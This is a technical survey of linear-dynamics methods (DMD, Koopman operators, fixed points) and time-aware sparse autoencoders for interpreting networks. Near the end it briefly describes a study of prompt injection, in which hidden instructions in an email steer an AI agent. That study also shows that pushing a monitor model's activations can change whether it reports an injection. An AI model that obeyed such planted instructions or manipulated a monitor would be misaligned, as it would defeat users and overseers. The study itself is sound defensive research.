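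### The Koopman operator

DMD fits a linear rule, but a network's real step rule $F$ is nonlinear. Koopman operator theory, which dates from Bernard Koopman's work in the 1930s, explains how a linear description can still be accurate. It follows functions of the state instead of the state itself. These functions are called *observables*, and an observable can be any number computed from an activation, such as a coordinate, the square of a coordinate or the activation's length. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns an observable $g$ into the function that gives its value one step later:

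$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

This is linear in $g$ for any $F$, because the next value of a sum of two observables is the sum of their next values. But there are infinitely many observables, so in general no finite matrix can represent $\mathcal{K}$.

Sometimes a few observables are enough. Suppose that $x_1$ becomes $0.9x_1$ and $x_2$ becomes $0.5x_2 + x_1^2$. No 2 × 2 matrix describes this rule because of the square. If we record $x_1^2$ as a third number, that number simply shrinks by a factor of 0.81 per step, and a 3 × 3 matrix describes the evolution of all three exactly. Adding functions of the state in this way is called *lifting*. *Extended DMD* lifts every recorded state with a list of functions and then fits a matrix to the lifted states as before. (Koopman papers call this list a dictionary. It has nothing to do with the dictionary of directions in a sparse autoencoder.)

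An observable that only gets rescaled at each step, such as $x_1$ or $x_1^2$ in this example, is an *eigenfunction* of the operator. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026) prove in *Koopman operator theory* that the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and that its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. Here 0.81 is the square of 0.9, so it isn't evidence of a second process. If we lifted the two-mode system of the worked example with squares and products, the fit would give five eigenvalues (0.9, 0.5, 0.81, 0.45 and 0.25), even though the system has only two modes.

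Choosing the functions is the hard part. The lifted rule is exact only if one step turns every function on the list into a weighted sum of functions on the list. Mezić and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which $x_1$ shrinks by a factor of 0.9 and $x_2$ follows a rule containing a sine and two squares. The functions 1, $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ give no error, but they leave out $x_2$. Adding $x_2$ gives a worst-case relative error of 4.8%, and also adding $x_2^2$ raises it to 82.3%, because the next value of $x_2^2$ contains many terms not on the list. A poor choice of functions can also produce eigenvalues that do not belong to the system. Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026) discuss this problem, called spectral pollution, in *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*.

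Lifting with products of coordinates has worked on small networks. *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation* (2026) replaces the five hidden layers of a network that recognises handwritten digits with one matrix. The inputs are 20 principal components, lifted with all their products up to a given degree. Going from products of up to two components to products of up to three raises the number of functions from 231 to 1,771 and the test accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8%. For an activation with 2,048 dimensions, even products of up to two coordinates would make about 2.1 million functions.

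*Kernel DMD* avoids listing the functions. A kernel is a formula that gives the dot product of two lifted states directly from the original states, so the size of the matrices depends on the number of recorded pairs rather than the number of functions. Kayal and Dashti tried a Gaussian kernel with five different widths on five exam subjects. Its lowest relative error was 0.64, more than three times that of ordinary DMD. Copying the previous layer gave a lower error, so the kernel probably suited these activations badly, and the result is only weak evidence that the layers have no nonlinearity worth modelling.

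A well-chosen lifting function can capture behavior that plain DMD handles poorly. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) included the logarithm of the activation's length among their lifting functions because residual-stream activations get longer with depth. The fit produced a separate real mode for this growth in all three models they studied, with eigenvalues of 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291, compared with measured growth of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. But a lifted mode is a pattern over functions, not a direction in the residual stream. To remove one from an activation, a researcher needs a second fitted map back to activation space, which adds error.

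### Stacking delays and modelling inputs

Sometimes the current state does not contain enough information to predict the next one. Consider a single number that follows a cosine with a period of ten steps: 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31 and so on. It passes through 0.31 on the way down and again on the way up, so no rule based on the current value alone can be right both times. The last two values are enough, because

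$$x_{k+1} = 1.618\,x_k - x_{k-1}.$$

*Delay stacking* joins several successive states into one long vector and runs DMD on these vectors. With two values per vector, DMD recovers this oscillation exactly, as a pair of eigenvalues with magnitude 1 and angle 36 degrees. Joshi and colleagues use a version called higher-order DMD, whose data matrix has a *Hankel* structure, meaning that each block of rows repeats the one above it shifted by one step. Stacking $d$ states makes every vector $d$ times as long and slightly reduces the number of vectors, which worsens the problem of fitting short texts.

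Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, applied delay stacking to small image and toy classifiers. Because each layer acts only once and so produces no sequence, they inserted ten extra layers before the layer of interest, trained only these to keep the network's output nearly the same, and treated the activations along the way as a trajectory of 12 states. Where a layer's output was narrower than its input, they padded it with −1.

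When the resulting DMD model replaced the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 95.8%. With a delay of 1 instead of 10, accuracy was only 28.2%, so the model's performance depends mostly on stacking successive states. But with a delay of 10, the DMD model needs 11 successive states as input, so the ten inserted nonlinear layers still have to run. The modes describe the path through these added layers at least as much as they describe anything in the original network.

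Another reason why the current state may not predict the next is that something outside the system acts on it. *DMD with control* adds an input $u_k$ with its own matrix,

$$x_{k+1} \approx A x_k + B u_k,$$

and fits $A$ and $B$ together. Leaving out an input that is correlated with the state biases $A$, because the fit credits the state with the input's effect. Dhor and Chen use this version to follow a single token through the layers of a transformer. What the attention module adds at each layer is the input, since it carries information from other tokens, and $A$ has to account for the rest.

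They acknowledge that calling this an outside input is a modelling choice, since attention also depends on the token's own vector. They therefore removed from the input everything the lifted state could predict linearly, and refitted. This moved the eigenvalues five to nine times as far as refitting on another half of the data would. Both versions are legitimate fits to the same activations, so anyone quoting a layer's eigenvalue also needs to say which convention produced it.

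### Koopman autoencoders

A *Koopman autoencoder* learns the lifting functions from data. An encoder network turns each state into a latent vector, a matrix $K$ advances the latent vector by one step, and a decoder network turns it back into a state. *Koopman-Operator Spectral Decomposition for Nonlinear Motion Suppression in Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced MRI* (2026), which applies the method to medical scans, describes three losses. Written as squared errors, they are

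$$\|x_k - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_k))\|^2, \quad \|\mathrm{enc}(x_{k+1}) - K\,\mathrm{enc}(x_k)\|^2, \quad \|x_{k+m} - \mathrm{dec}(K^m\,\mathrm{enc}(x_k))\|^2.$$

They penalise errors in reconstructing the state, departures from linear dynamics in the latent space, and errors in predicting the state $m$ steps ahead. Linearity alone is not enough, because an encoder that maps every state to zero satisfies it perfectly.

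Unlike the loss of a sparse autoencoder, none of these favours sparse latents, so any interpretation has to come from the eigenvalues of $K$ or from decoding its modes.

In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) apply the method to the layers of small classifiers. Their autoencoder is a surrogate for the network and predicts how representations change from the network's input to its output. An extra term in the training objective preserves the topology of the representations, roughly how the data points cluster and connect. The latent rule is easy to edit because it is linear, and they edit it to make the classifier forget a chosen class.

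Lifted models in general are weak at long predictions. If a latent vector contains both $x_1$ and $x_1^2$, small errors in the matrix accumulate, so after a few steps the second entry is no longer the square of the first and the vector no longer corresponds to any state. *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* (Fathi, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with periodic re-encoding, which decodes the latent vector to a state and encodes that state again. Mezić and colleagues do the same every four steps in their simulations. Re-encoding improves the forecasts, but the corrected model is no longer a single linear rule, and its half-lives hold only between corrections.

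### Fixed points of recurrent networks

DMD uses recorded states and never looks at the network's weights. David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed a method for recurrent networks in 2013 that starts from the update function $F$ itself. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) describe it in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. A researcher holds the input at a constant value $u^*$ and searches for hidden states that barely change, by minimising

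$$\|h - F(h, u^*)\|^2$$

from many starting points that the network has visited. States where this reaches zero are *fixed points*, and states where it is merely small are *slow points*. The researcher then computes the *Jacobian* $J$ at each one, the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ with respect to the hidden state. Close to a fixed point $h^*$ and with the input unchanged,

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*),$$

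so the eigenvalues of $J$ have the same reading as those in DMD. If they are all smaller than 1 in magnitude, nearby states return to the fixed point, and any eigenvalue larger than 1 gives a direction of escape.

A network with a single hidden number and the rule $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ shows what this adds. It has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. The derivative is 2 at zero and 0.17 at the other two, so any positive starting value leads to about 0.96 and any negative one to about −0.96, which means the network stores one bit. DMD could not find this, because a rule of the form $h_t = a\,h_{t-1}$ cannot have two isolated fixed points. But each linearisation is accurate only near its own fixed point. The one around 0.96 predicts that $h = 0.1$ will move to 0.81, when it moves to 0.20.

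The Hartman–Grobman theorem supports the method mathematically. It states that near a fixed point a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation, provided that no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. Networks that have to remember something tend to have eigenvalues with magnitudes close to 1. When Smith and colleagues trained networks to store three bits, each of the eight fixed points typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. They report that the theorem's exception has not seemed to be a major problem in practice.

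Searching for fixed points gives no rule for which one to linearise around at a given hidden state, and errors build up quickly when the linearised system runs for many steps, so earlier work was limited to predicting one step at a time.

Naiman and Azencot (2023), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, also object that the method is local, and propose a single global matrix instead. They express the hidden states in terms of their principal components and fit one step rule to the coefficients, a variant of DMD. In a network that classifies film reviews, they found four slow modes where earlier fixed-point work had identified one dominant direction. A global matrix removes the need to choose between fixed points, but a matrix acting on the unlifted state cannot represent several separate resting points, as the one-bit network shows. It suits networks that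 accumulate evidence along a few directions better than networks that jump between stored alternatives.

### One matrix per regime

A *switching linear system* is a compromise between one global matrix and many local ones. It has a small number of regimes, each with its own matrix, and a hidden label $z_t$ that records which regime is active:

$$h_t \approx A^{(z_t)} h_{t-1} + V^{(z_t)} u_t + b^{(z_t)}.$$

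The fitting procedure must estimate the labels and the matrices together. In the basic version, the label changes at random with fixed probabilities; in the recurrent version, these probabilities depend on the current state. The researcher chooses the number of regimes, and adding more improves the fit but makes the result harder to interpret.

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) fitted such a system to language models' final-layer activations, sampled at the end of each sentence of written-out reasoning. A single matrix explained about 51% of the variance in the next state, and four regimes, each with its own matrix, explained about 68%. Using four times as many matrices should improve the fit somewhat, but the 68% was measured on held-out texts. The result supports the claim that one matrix is too few, but doesn't show whether the four regimes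 correspond to distinct kinds of reasoning.

Smith and colleagues combined switching with fixed points. In their *Jacobian* switching system, an extra network $E$ takes the current state and outputs the point $e_t$ around which to linearise, and the recurrent network's Jacobians at that point are used as the matrices. The regimes can therefore vary continuously and don't need separate matrices. Training adds two penalties to the task losses, one for the distance of $e_t$ from a fixed point and one for the difference between the switching system's states and the recurrent network's.

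On the three-bit memory task, the linearised system could run through whole trials with much less error than the standard method made when predicting single steps. However, the recurrent network trains alongside its approximation, which pushes the network towards dynamics that are easy to linearise. The method produces an interpretable network, but it cannot be applied unchanged to one that is already trained.

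### Fitting layers and tokens

Plain DMD assumes that each step is close to linear, that the same rule applies at every step, and that nothing outside the state affects the next step. Transformers fit these assumptions imperfectly, and in different ways along the two main step axes.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the step from one layer to the next is close to linear over most of the model's depth. Kayal and Dashti's matrix explained about 99% of the variance, by their measure, for steps between layer 3 and layer 33. It explained 73% for the last step and −4% for the first, which is slightly worse than predicting a vector of zeros. Each prediction started from the true activation at the previous layer, so these figures do not show that the matrix could predict an activation across many layers. Since each layer adds to the vector it receives, we should expect eigenvalues near 1 even from layers that do little.

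The assumption of a single rule is harder to defend, because each layer has its own weights. Dhor and Chen compared one matrix per layer with a single matrix for all the layers they analysed. The single matrix predicted held-out transitions 39% worse in GPT-2 small, 22% worse in Gemma 2 2B and 16% worse in Qwen3-8B.

Separate matrices fit better, but their eigenvalues lose their usual meaning because each matrix is applied only once. For example, suppose one layer sends (0, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, 0) to zero, and the next sends (1, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to zero. Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice would send every vector to zero. But the two layers in sequence send (0, 1) to (0, 4). A half-life measured in layers makes sense only for a pooled matrix or for a run of layers whose matrices are nearly the same.

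This difficulty is greater for fixed-point analysis, which needs one function that can be applied repeatedly to its own output. The layers of an ordinary transformer do not provide one. If a network's layers differ in width, the maps between them cannot be written as square matrices without padding. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use *composition operators*, which generalise the Koopman operator to maps between different spaces. The resulting matrices are rectangular, so they have singular values but no eigenvalues. Singular values can show how strongly a map preserves a pattern, but not how fast the pattern decays.

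Predicting the activation at one token from the activation at the previous token is difficult because each token brings new input. The activation at "river" does not determine that the next word is "bank", so a matrix applied only to that activation can at best predict an average over likely continuations. Adding the new token's starting vector as a control input would solve this problem, but would not account for attention to earlier tokens. Stacking $d$ states covers only the last $d$ tokens, and a state that included every earlier activation would grow with the text.

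Naiman and Azencot discard the inputs and justify this by treating the text itself as a dynamical system, in which each word follows from the one before by some unknown rule. The hidden states then count as observations of that system. This gives the fit a mathematical basis, but it also means that the eigenvalues describe the network and its texts together, so the same network could have different eigenvalues on a different kind of text.

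## Sparse dictionaries that model change over time

SAEs ignore the order of tokens, and DMD's step rules fit text poorly. Since 2025, several groups have tried to combine the two approaches by keeping the sparse dictionary and building time into its loss, architecture or training data.

### The assumption inside the loss

For a whole text, the SAE loss is a sum over tokens of a squared error and a sparsity penalty $R$. *Priors in Time* reads this sum as Bayesian inference, following Olshausen and Field's reading of sparse coding. Minimising the loss then means finding the most probable codes $z_1, \ldots, z_T$ given the activations. The squared error corresponds to the likelihood and the penalty to the prior, which is

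$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_t \exp(-\lambda R(z_t)).$$

Because this joint distribution is a product of identical factors, one per token, the codes at different tokens are independent, and the number of active features has the same distribution at every position.

Activations from two pretrained language models fit neither assumption. The paper estimated their *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations at one position vary from text to text. It rose steadily with position, but stayed almost constant in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position. The activations also overlapped heavily with earlier ones. Projecting an activation onto the space spanned by the preceding 500 explained up to 80% of its variance.

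That 80% measures overlap rather than prediction, because the projection uses the present activation to choose the best weights for the past ones. Some overlap would also occur by chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and 500 random directions in that space would capture about 22% of a random vector, which is still far below 80%.

The paper also proves that if activations around some point lie on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, and an SAE reconstructs them accurately with $K \leq m$ active features, then some activations close to that point must have different sets of active features. This is called *support switching*.

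For example, the days of the week can be placed around a circle. An SAE with seven evenly spaced directions and one active feature has to divide the circle into seven arcs of about 51 degrees. Two activations one degree either side of a boundary are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their codes share no active feature and so have a similarity of zero. Adding directions would shorten the arcs and create more boundaries. As an activation drifted smoothly around the circle, the active feature would change suddenly at each boundary.

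### When a wrong prior does damage

Codes can be correct even if the prior is wrong. The encoder computes each code from an activation, so similar successive activations will tend to have similar codes.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which do not model time. They measured how much later activations still pointed along a feature's direction after the feature became active. This alignment faded gradually, at very different rates for different features. It faded faster when they joined sentences from different documents, a control that preserves the grammar within each sentence but removes the continuing topic. Part of the persistence therefore comes from the document as a whole.

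A second experiment showed that the codes still miss some information. Adding a weighted copy of the features from a few tokens earlier reduced the SAE's error on held-out text, but adding features from unrelated documents did not.

More training data can improve the dictionary even if the prior is wrong, but each code still depends on a single activation. If several codes reconstruct that activation about equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior. A longer training run could not help with this choice, but information from earlier tokens could.

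A TopK SAE fixes the number of active features per token, which is more restrictive if later tokens need more of them. This is less of a problem for BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which constrain only the average number.

Video gives some evidence of the damage. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained TopK SAEs on activations from DINOv2, an image model applied to each frame. The average correlation between a feature's strengths in consecutive frames was 0.277, compared with 0.435 for the raw activations, a drop of 36%. They attribute the drop to the hard selection step, since a slight change in the image can alter which 64 features are kept. But small changes near any threshold can switch a feature on or off, so some of the drop may come from sparsity in general.

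### Dividing slow from fast in advance

*Priors in Time* proposes *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part that share one dictionary:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

An attention layer compares the current activation with earlier ones and combines the earlier activations' codes into the predictable code $z_{p,t}$. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder, $x_t - D z_{p,t}$, as the sparse novel code $z_{n,t}$. The independence assumption applies only to the novel part, although the paper acknowledges that it may be wrong there too. The predictable part is whatever can be built from the earlier codes, which may be more than could be forecast from them, because the current activation helps to choose the attention weights.

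In a version trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part made up 74–81% of the reconstruction by vector length. Alone, it explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part alone explained 64–66%. We would expect this pattern if much of the predictable part is a large vector that hardly changes from token to token.

The predictable codes change mostly slowly. The paper split the activations into slow and fast components by frequency and compared each with the codes, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The predictable codes scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, while the novel codes scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs fell in between, scoring about 0.36 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one.

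The method also found structure in text. In 50 synthetic stories with marked event boundaries, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if both tokens came from the same event, while SAE codes had low similarity either way. The method was also tested on garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. Changing "old" to "sailors", which removes the ambiguity, greatly altered the similarities between SAE codes but left those between predictable codes almost unchanged.

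The paper takes the second result as a sign that the predictable part captures the information a model needs to parse such sentences. That interpretation seems too strong. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "man" contains no information from "the boat" and cannot reflect how the sentence turns out. A running average of recent activations would also change little when one word changes and would give similar vectors to neighbouring tokens in a story.

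Training is difficult because the two parts compete to explain the same activation. In Llama models, the novel part often dominated and left the predictable part useless. Replacing TopK with BatchTopK fixed this. At about 81% of Llama's depth, the predictable part no longer dominated. The paper suggests that later layers discard context to predict the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit them better.

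A simpler approach leaves the encoder alone and changes only the loss. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, designate 20% of the features as high-level. These have to rebuild the activation by themselves, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and an extra loss rewards them for agreeing on adjacent tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the high-level code at token $t$ of text $i$ and $s$ is cosine similarity, the extra loss is

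$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_j \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})},$$

plus a matching term that starts from the earlier token. The numerator rewards similarity to the previous token of the same text. The denominator penalises similarity to other texts in the batch, which rules out the trivial solution of features that never change.

The main effect was to separate slowly changing features from quickly changing ones. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest jump in a feature's strength between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so a lower score means a smoother feature. On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level features scored 0.10 and the rest 0.15, while the corresponding groups in a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.15 and 0.12. The score for the whole dictionary was only slightly lower than the Matryoshka SAE's, at 0.13 compared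 with 0.14.

Classifiers trained on Temporal SAE features were better than those trained on Matryoshka or BatchTopK features at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and only slightly less accurate on parts of speech. Their success at matching tokens to questions is less impressive than their success at identifying subjects, because the Temporal SAE's training loss directly rewards codes that distinguish one text from another.

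Both gains depend on the contrast with other texts. On the small model Pythia-160M, a plain penalty on differences between adjacent codes lowered accuracy by 0.07 on subjects and 0.10 on question identity. Comparing each token with a random one from the previous two dozen or so, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy on question identity by 0.11 and lowered it on parts of speech by 0.10. The researcher therefore decides what counts as high-level, partly by setting the size of the group and choosing which tokens to compare.

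The features also helped analyze a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. They showed that people tended to reject the longer answer, apparently because harmful answers that complied with a request were longer than unhelpful refusals.

The separation between the groups has not fully replicated. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, the high-level group was smoother than the low-level group on Gemma 2 2B but rougher on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-160M, they measured 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level group, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had found 0.09 and 0.17.

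Dokme and Vishwanath applied the same kind of loss to video, pairing each image patch with the patch in the same place in the next frame. A larger weight on this loss made the features steadier but reconstruction worse. A high weight combined with Matryoshka groups raised the features' frame-to-frame correlation to 0.462, above the 0.435 of the raw activations. This is not obviously an improvement, because if features are steadier than the activations they describe, the training objective has added some of that steadiness.

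### Averages with learned and fixed windows

Both of these methods fix in advance which part of the code will be slow. Luo and colleagues instead give every feature its own timescale and let training set it. In their *Persistent SAE*, a BatchTopK encoder produces a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for feature $j$ at token $t$, and the decoder reads a running average of it:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

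If remembering a feature helps to rebuild later activations, training raises $\lambda_j$, up to a limit of 0.999.

This is close to DMD with control. The state is the list of feature strengths, the input is the encoder's output at the new token, and the step matrix is diagonal with the $\lambda_j$ as its eigenvalues. Each feature therefore has a half-life, which reaches 693 tokens at the maximum $\lambda_j$ of 0.999. Training used sequences of 256 tokens, so the longest half-lives are extrapolations. The model is much more restricted than ordinary DMD, since features can only fade between inputs and cannot oscillate, grow or affect one another. Features that fade slowly also build up slowly, so with $\lambda_j$ = 0.99 a feature has to stay active for 69 tokens to reach half its full strength.

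Most features were fast, and a few were slow. Luo and colleagues compared the slowest 1%, about 160 features, with the fastest half. On Gemma 2 2B, written explanations predicted the activity of fast features (a score of 0.89) better than that of slow ones (0.79). Fast features were more often active on nouns, and slow features on punctuation and conjunctions.

Slow features held more information about topic. A classifier was used to identify the current subject from a fraction of the features, in text spliced together from exam questions on different subjects. Choosing the slowest features worked almost as well as choosing features using the subject labels.

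Some of these results follow from averaging. A running average is smooth by construction, so the slow features' very low roughness (0.03 on Gemma 2 2B) is expected, and averaging over many tokens should make a topic easier to detect. The important comparison is therefore with an ordinary SAE whose features are averaged after training. Luo and colleagues report that learning the features and timescales together worked better than averaging afterward. Their method adds one parameter per feature, about 16,000 in all, whereas the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion for a dictionary of the same size.

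In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average all the activations in a fixed window, one turn of a conversation, and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. Details of single tokens tend to cancel out, while anything present throughout the turn remains. The researchers ran a million chatbot conversations through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on 1.58 million averages instead of 266 million activations.

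Shuffling the activations within a turn would leave the average unchanged, so this is a static method applied to whole turns rather than individual activations. The average is also unavailable until the turn ends, so the method is better suited to analysing finished transcripts than to monitoring a model as it writes.

One example is the false statement that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The per-token SAE features with the highest total activation over the turn were about digits and numerical reasoning, and none of them marked the error.

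For each of 2,000 turns, a language model used a summary with 24 fields to judge which list of feature descriptions gave a fuller account of the turn. Turn-averaged features, which are broader, won 87.9% of their comparisons on average. But when the judge had to match a list to the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% of the time with the peak activations of per-token features, which are more specific.

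Some of the difference in breadth in the first result could come from the description prompts rather than the features. Claude described turn-averaged features from whole turns, but described per-token features from examples with individual tokens highlighted.

The clearest benefit of turn averages is smaller *attribution graphs*, which link features that affect one another across layers and normally grow with the length of the text. Der and colleagues estimate that a 10-turn, 250-token conversation needs about 5,000 nodes with turn averages and 128,000 with per-token features. They asked eight questions, each about one paragraph of a 12-paragraph system prompt, and in every case the right paragraph had more weight in the graph than it did for a neutral question. Per-token graphs showed nearly identical margins, so turn averages made the graphs smaller but not more accurate.

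### Linear dynamics first, dictionary second

Another way to combine the two families is to fit a step rule and then build a dictionary from its errors. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) did this in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. A step rule suits these denoising steps better than it suits tokens, because the prompt normally stays the same throughout.

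1. They recorded the output of one layer at six of the 50 steps, for 64 positions in each of 50,000 images.
2. For each position and each of the five transitions, they fitted a matrix $W_i$ and a constant $b_i$ that predict the activation from the one before.
3. They kept the first activation $x_0$ and replaced each later one by its error, $r_i = x_i - (W_i x_{i-1} + b_i)$.
4. They joined $x_0, r_1, \ldots, r_5$ into one long vector and trained a BatchTopK SAE on these vectors, so that a single code describes the whole sequence.

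Suppose a signal of size 1 appears at the third step and then shrinks by 10% per step. The raw sequence is (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73), and a feature that describes it must cover four steps. If the fitted rule predicts each value as 0.9 times the previous one, the prediction errors are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A feature that describes the errors needs to cover only the third step, because the later values follow from the rule.

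No information disappears, because the original sequence can be recovered exactly from the errors. Yeung and colleagues prove that their SAE is equivalent to one trained on the raw sequences with a different measure of error,

$$(x-\hat{x})^\top M\,(x-\hat{x}), \qquad M = L^\top \Sigma^{-2} L,$$

where $x$ is now the whole sequence, $L$ is the matrix that turns sequences into errors, apart from constants, and $\Sigma$ rescales them. An ordinary SAE on the same sequences spends its features on whatever is present at each step. This one spends them on what changes.

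The results matched this description. The new SAE explained 31% of the variance in the step-to-step errors, against 18% for an SAE trained on raw sequences. In 64% of the new SAE's features, at least three fifths of the change took place at a single transition, compared with 4% for the raw-sequence SAE. Measuring change by simple differences between steps narrowed that gap to 59% against 37%, so the choice of coordinates accounts for part of it.

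A better test used changes with known timing. Yeung and colleagues took 290 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger, and switched from the first to the second at one of four steps. They estimated when the switch happened by taking the five features whose strengths changed most and checking the steps at which those features act. The estimate was right 60% of the time. With the SAE trained on raw sequences, it was right 25% of the time, the chance rate.

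Separate SAEs for each step contained even more information about timing. A classifier using all their features found the right step 63% of the time, compared with 45% for the combined SAE. But a separate SAE cannot follow one feature through the whole process. The method also worked on a diffusion transformer, where five features located a switch in image class with 62% accuracy, compared with 54% for an SAE shared across steps and 33% by chance.

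### What the slow part costs and whether the network uses it

The methods differ greatly in what they treat as slow-changing and in how much accuracy they lose by doing so. Scores in the table are variance explained except where noted, and they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Slow part | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | What earlier activations can express | 0.79 | 0.79 (BatchTopK, web text) |
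| Temporal SAE | Features that agree on adjacent tokens | 0.75 | 0.76 (BatchTopK) |
| Persistent SAE | Features with a long learned half-life | 0.73 | 0.73 (BatchTopK) |
| Turn-averaged SAE | The mean over a turn | Error of 1.80 on single tokens, where predicting zeros gives 1 | Error of 0.16 (per-token SAE) |
| Residualised SAE | What a linear rule carries forward | 0.47 | 0.58 (SAE on raw sequences) |

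The first three methods lose almost no reconstruction accuracy, though the comparisons give them a slight advantage. The predictable part in Temporal Feature Analysis has no sparsity limit, so its total code has more active entries than the SAE's. The decoder of a Persistent SAE also uses more than 20 nonzero entries, but its accuracy stayed in the range of standard SAEs when Luo and colleagues restricted it to 20. In the same group's comparison, the Temporal SAE explained 70% of the variance and BatchTopK 73%, a larger loss than Bhalla and colleagues reported. Turn-averaged SAEs cannot describe single tokens, but a *nested* version, which trains one group of features on averages and the full set on tokens, reached an error of 0.17 on tokens and 0.12 on averages.

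*Priors in Time* comes closest to testing whether the network uses the slow part. In its task, a model reads a random walk on a small graph whose nodes are ordinary words. The model gradually learns which words are neighbours, and the predictable codes form a map of the graph. The paper replaced the final token's position on this map with that of another node, and checked whether the model then predicted the new node's neighbours. The model did so for four of the nine nodes, and for none of them when the edit used other codes. This evidence is real but patchy, and it comes from one artificial task.

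Bhalla and colleagues steered a model's output by amplifying a total of 30 features. For the same strength of effect, high-level features left the text more coherent than features from other SAEs, which often made the model repeat a word. This shows that later layers respond to these directions, but not that they rely on them in ordinary text.

Luo and colleagues studied prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. They ran records of agents through Gemma 2 2B as a monitor and trained a classifier to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted text. Fast features worked best at that point, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while slow features kept a clearer signal. Pushing the monitor's activations along the slow features' direction changed its answer about whether an injection had occurred more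 than pushing along other features' directions did. They note that this affects the monitor, not the agent. They applied the push at the final token of the question, so the experiment does not show that information carried forward from the injection produced the monitor's answer.

For turn-averaged features, Der and colleagues made 36,000 interventions across the three types of SAE. They added a feature's direction to every token in a turn and measured the effect on a feature in a later layer. The sign of the effect almost always matched the attribution graph, but its size matched less well than it did for per-token features. The network therefore passes such changes on roughly as the graph predicts, but this is weak evidence about whether its answers depend on them. Dokme and Vishwanath's ablation has a similar limitation. Removing ten features lowered accuracy by 9.3 percentage points,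 but this was the accuracy of a classifier trained on the SAE's features, not of the video model.

These experiments add, swap or remove individual directions. A more direct test would remove the entire slowly changing part of the activations over a stretch of text and check whether the model's output goes off topic but stays grammatical. As a control, the same amount would be removed in random directions.

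### Writes to a recurrent state

The running average $h$ in a Persistent SAE exists only in the SAE. A transformer has no such store, because at every token its attention reads the earlier tokens again. Some recent language models, including Qwen3.5, do have one in part of their layers. In a *Gated DeltaNet* layer, each head keeps a matrix $S$ and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

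The last term is the new *write*, a matrix built from two vectors, so it has rank 1. The gate $\alpha_t$ makes older writes fade, and later tokens read the matrix with a query vector.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trains an SAE on these matrices whose dictionary entries are also rank-1 matrices, so one entry can replace one write. Wherever an entry was active, Young removed the model's own write, inserted the entry at the strength the SAE gave it, and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, this changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did. Inserting a random rank-1 matrix at the same strength usually changed them more than deletion did. In Mamba-2, another recurrent design, the entry did better than deletion at 88.1% of positions.

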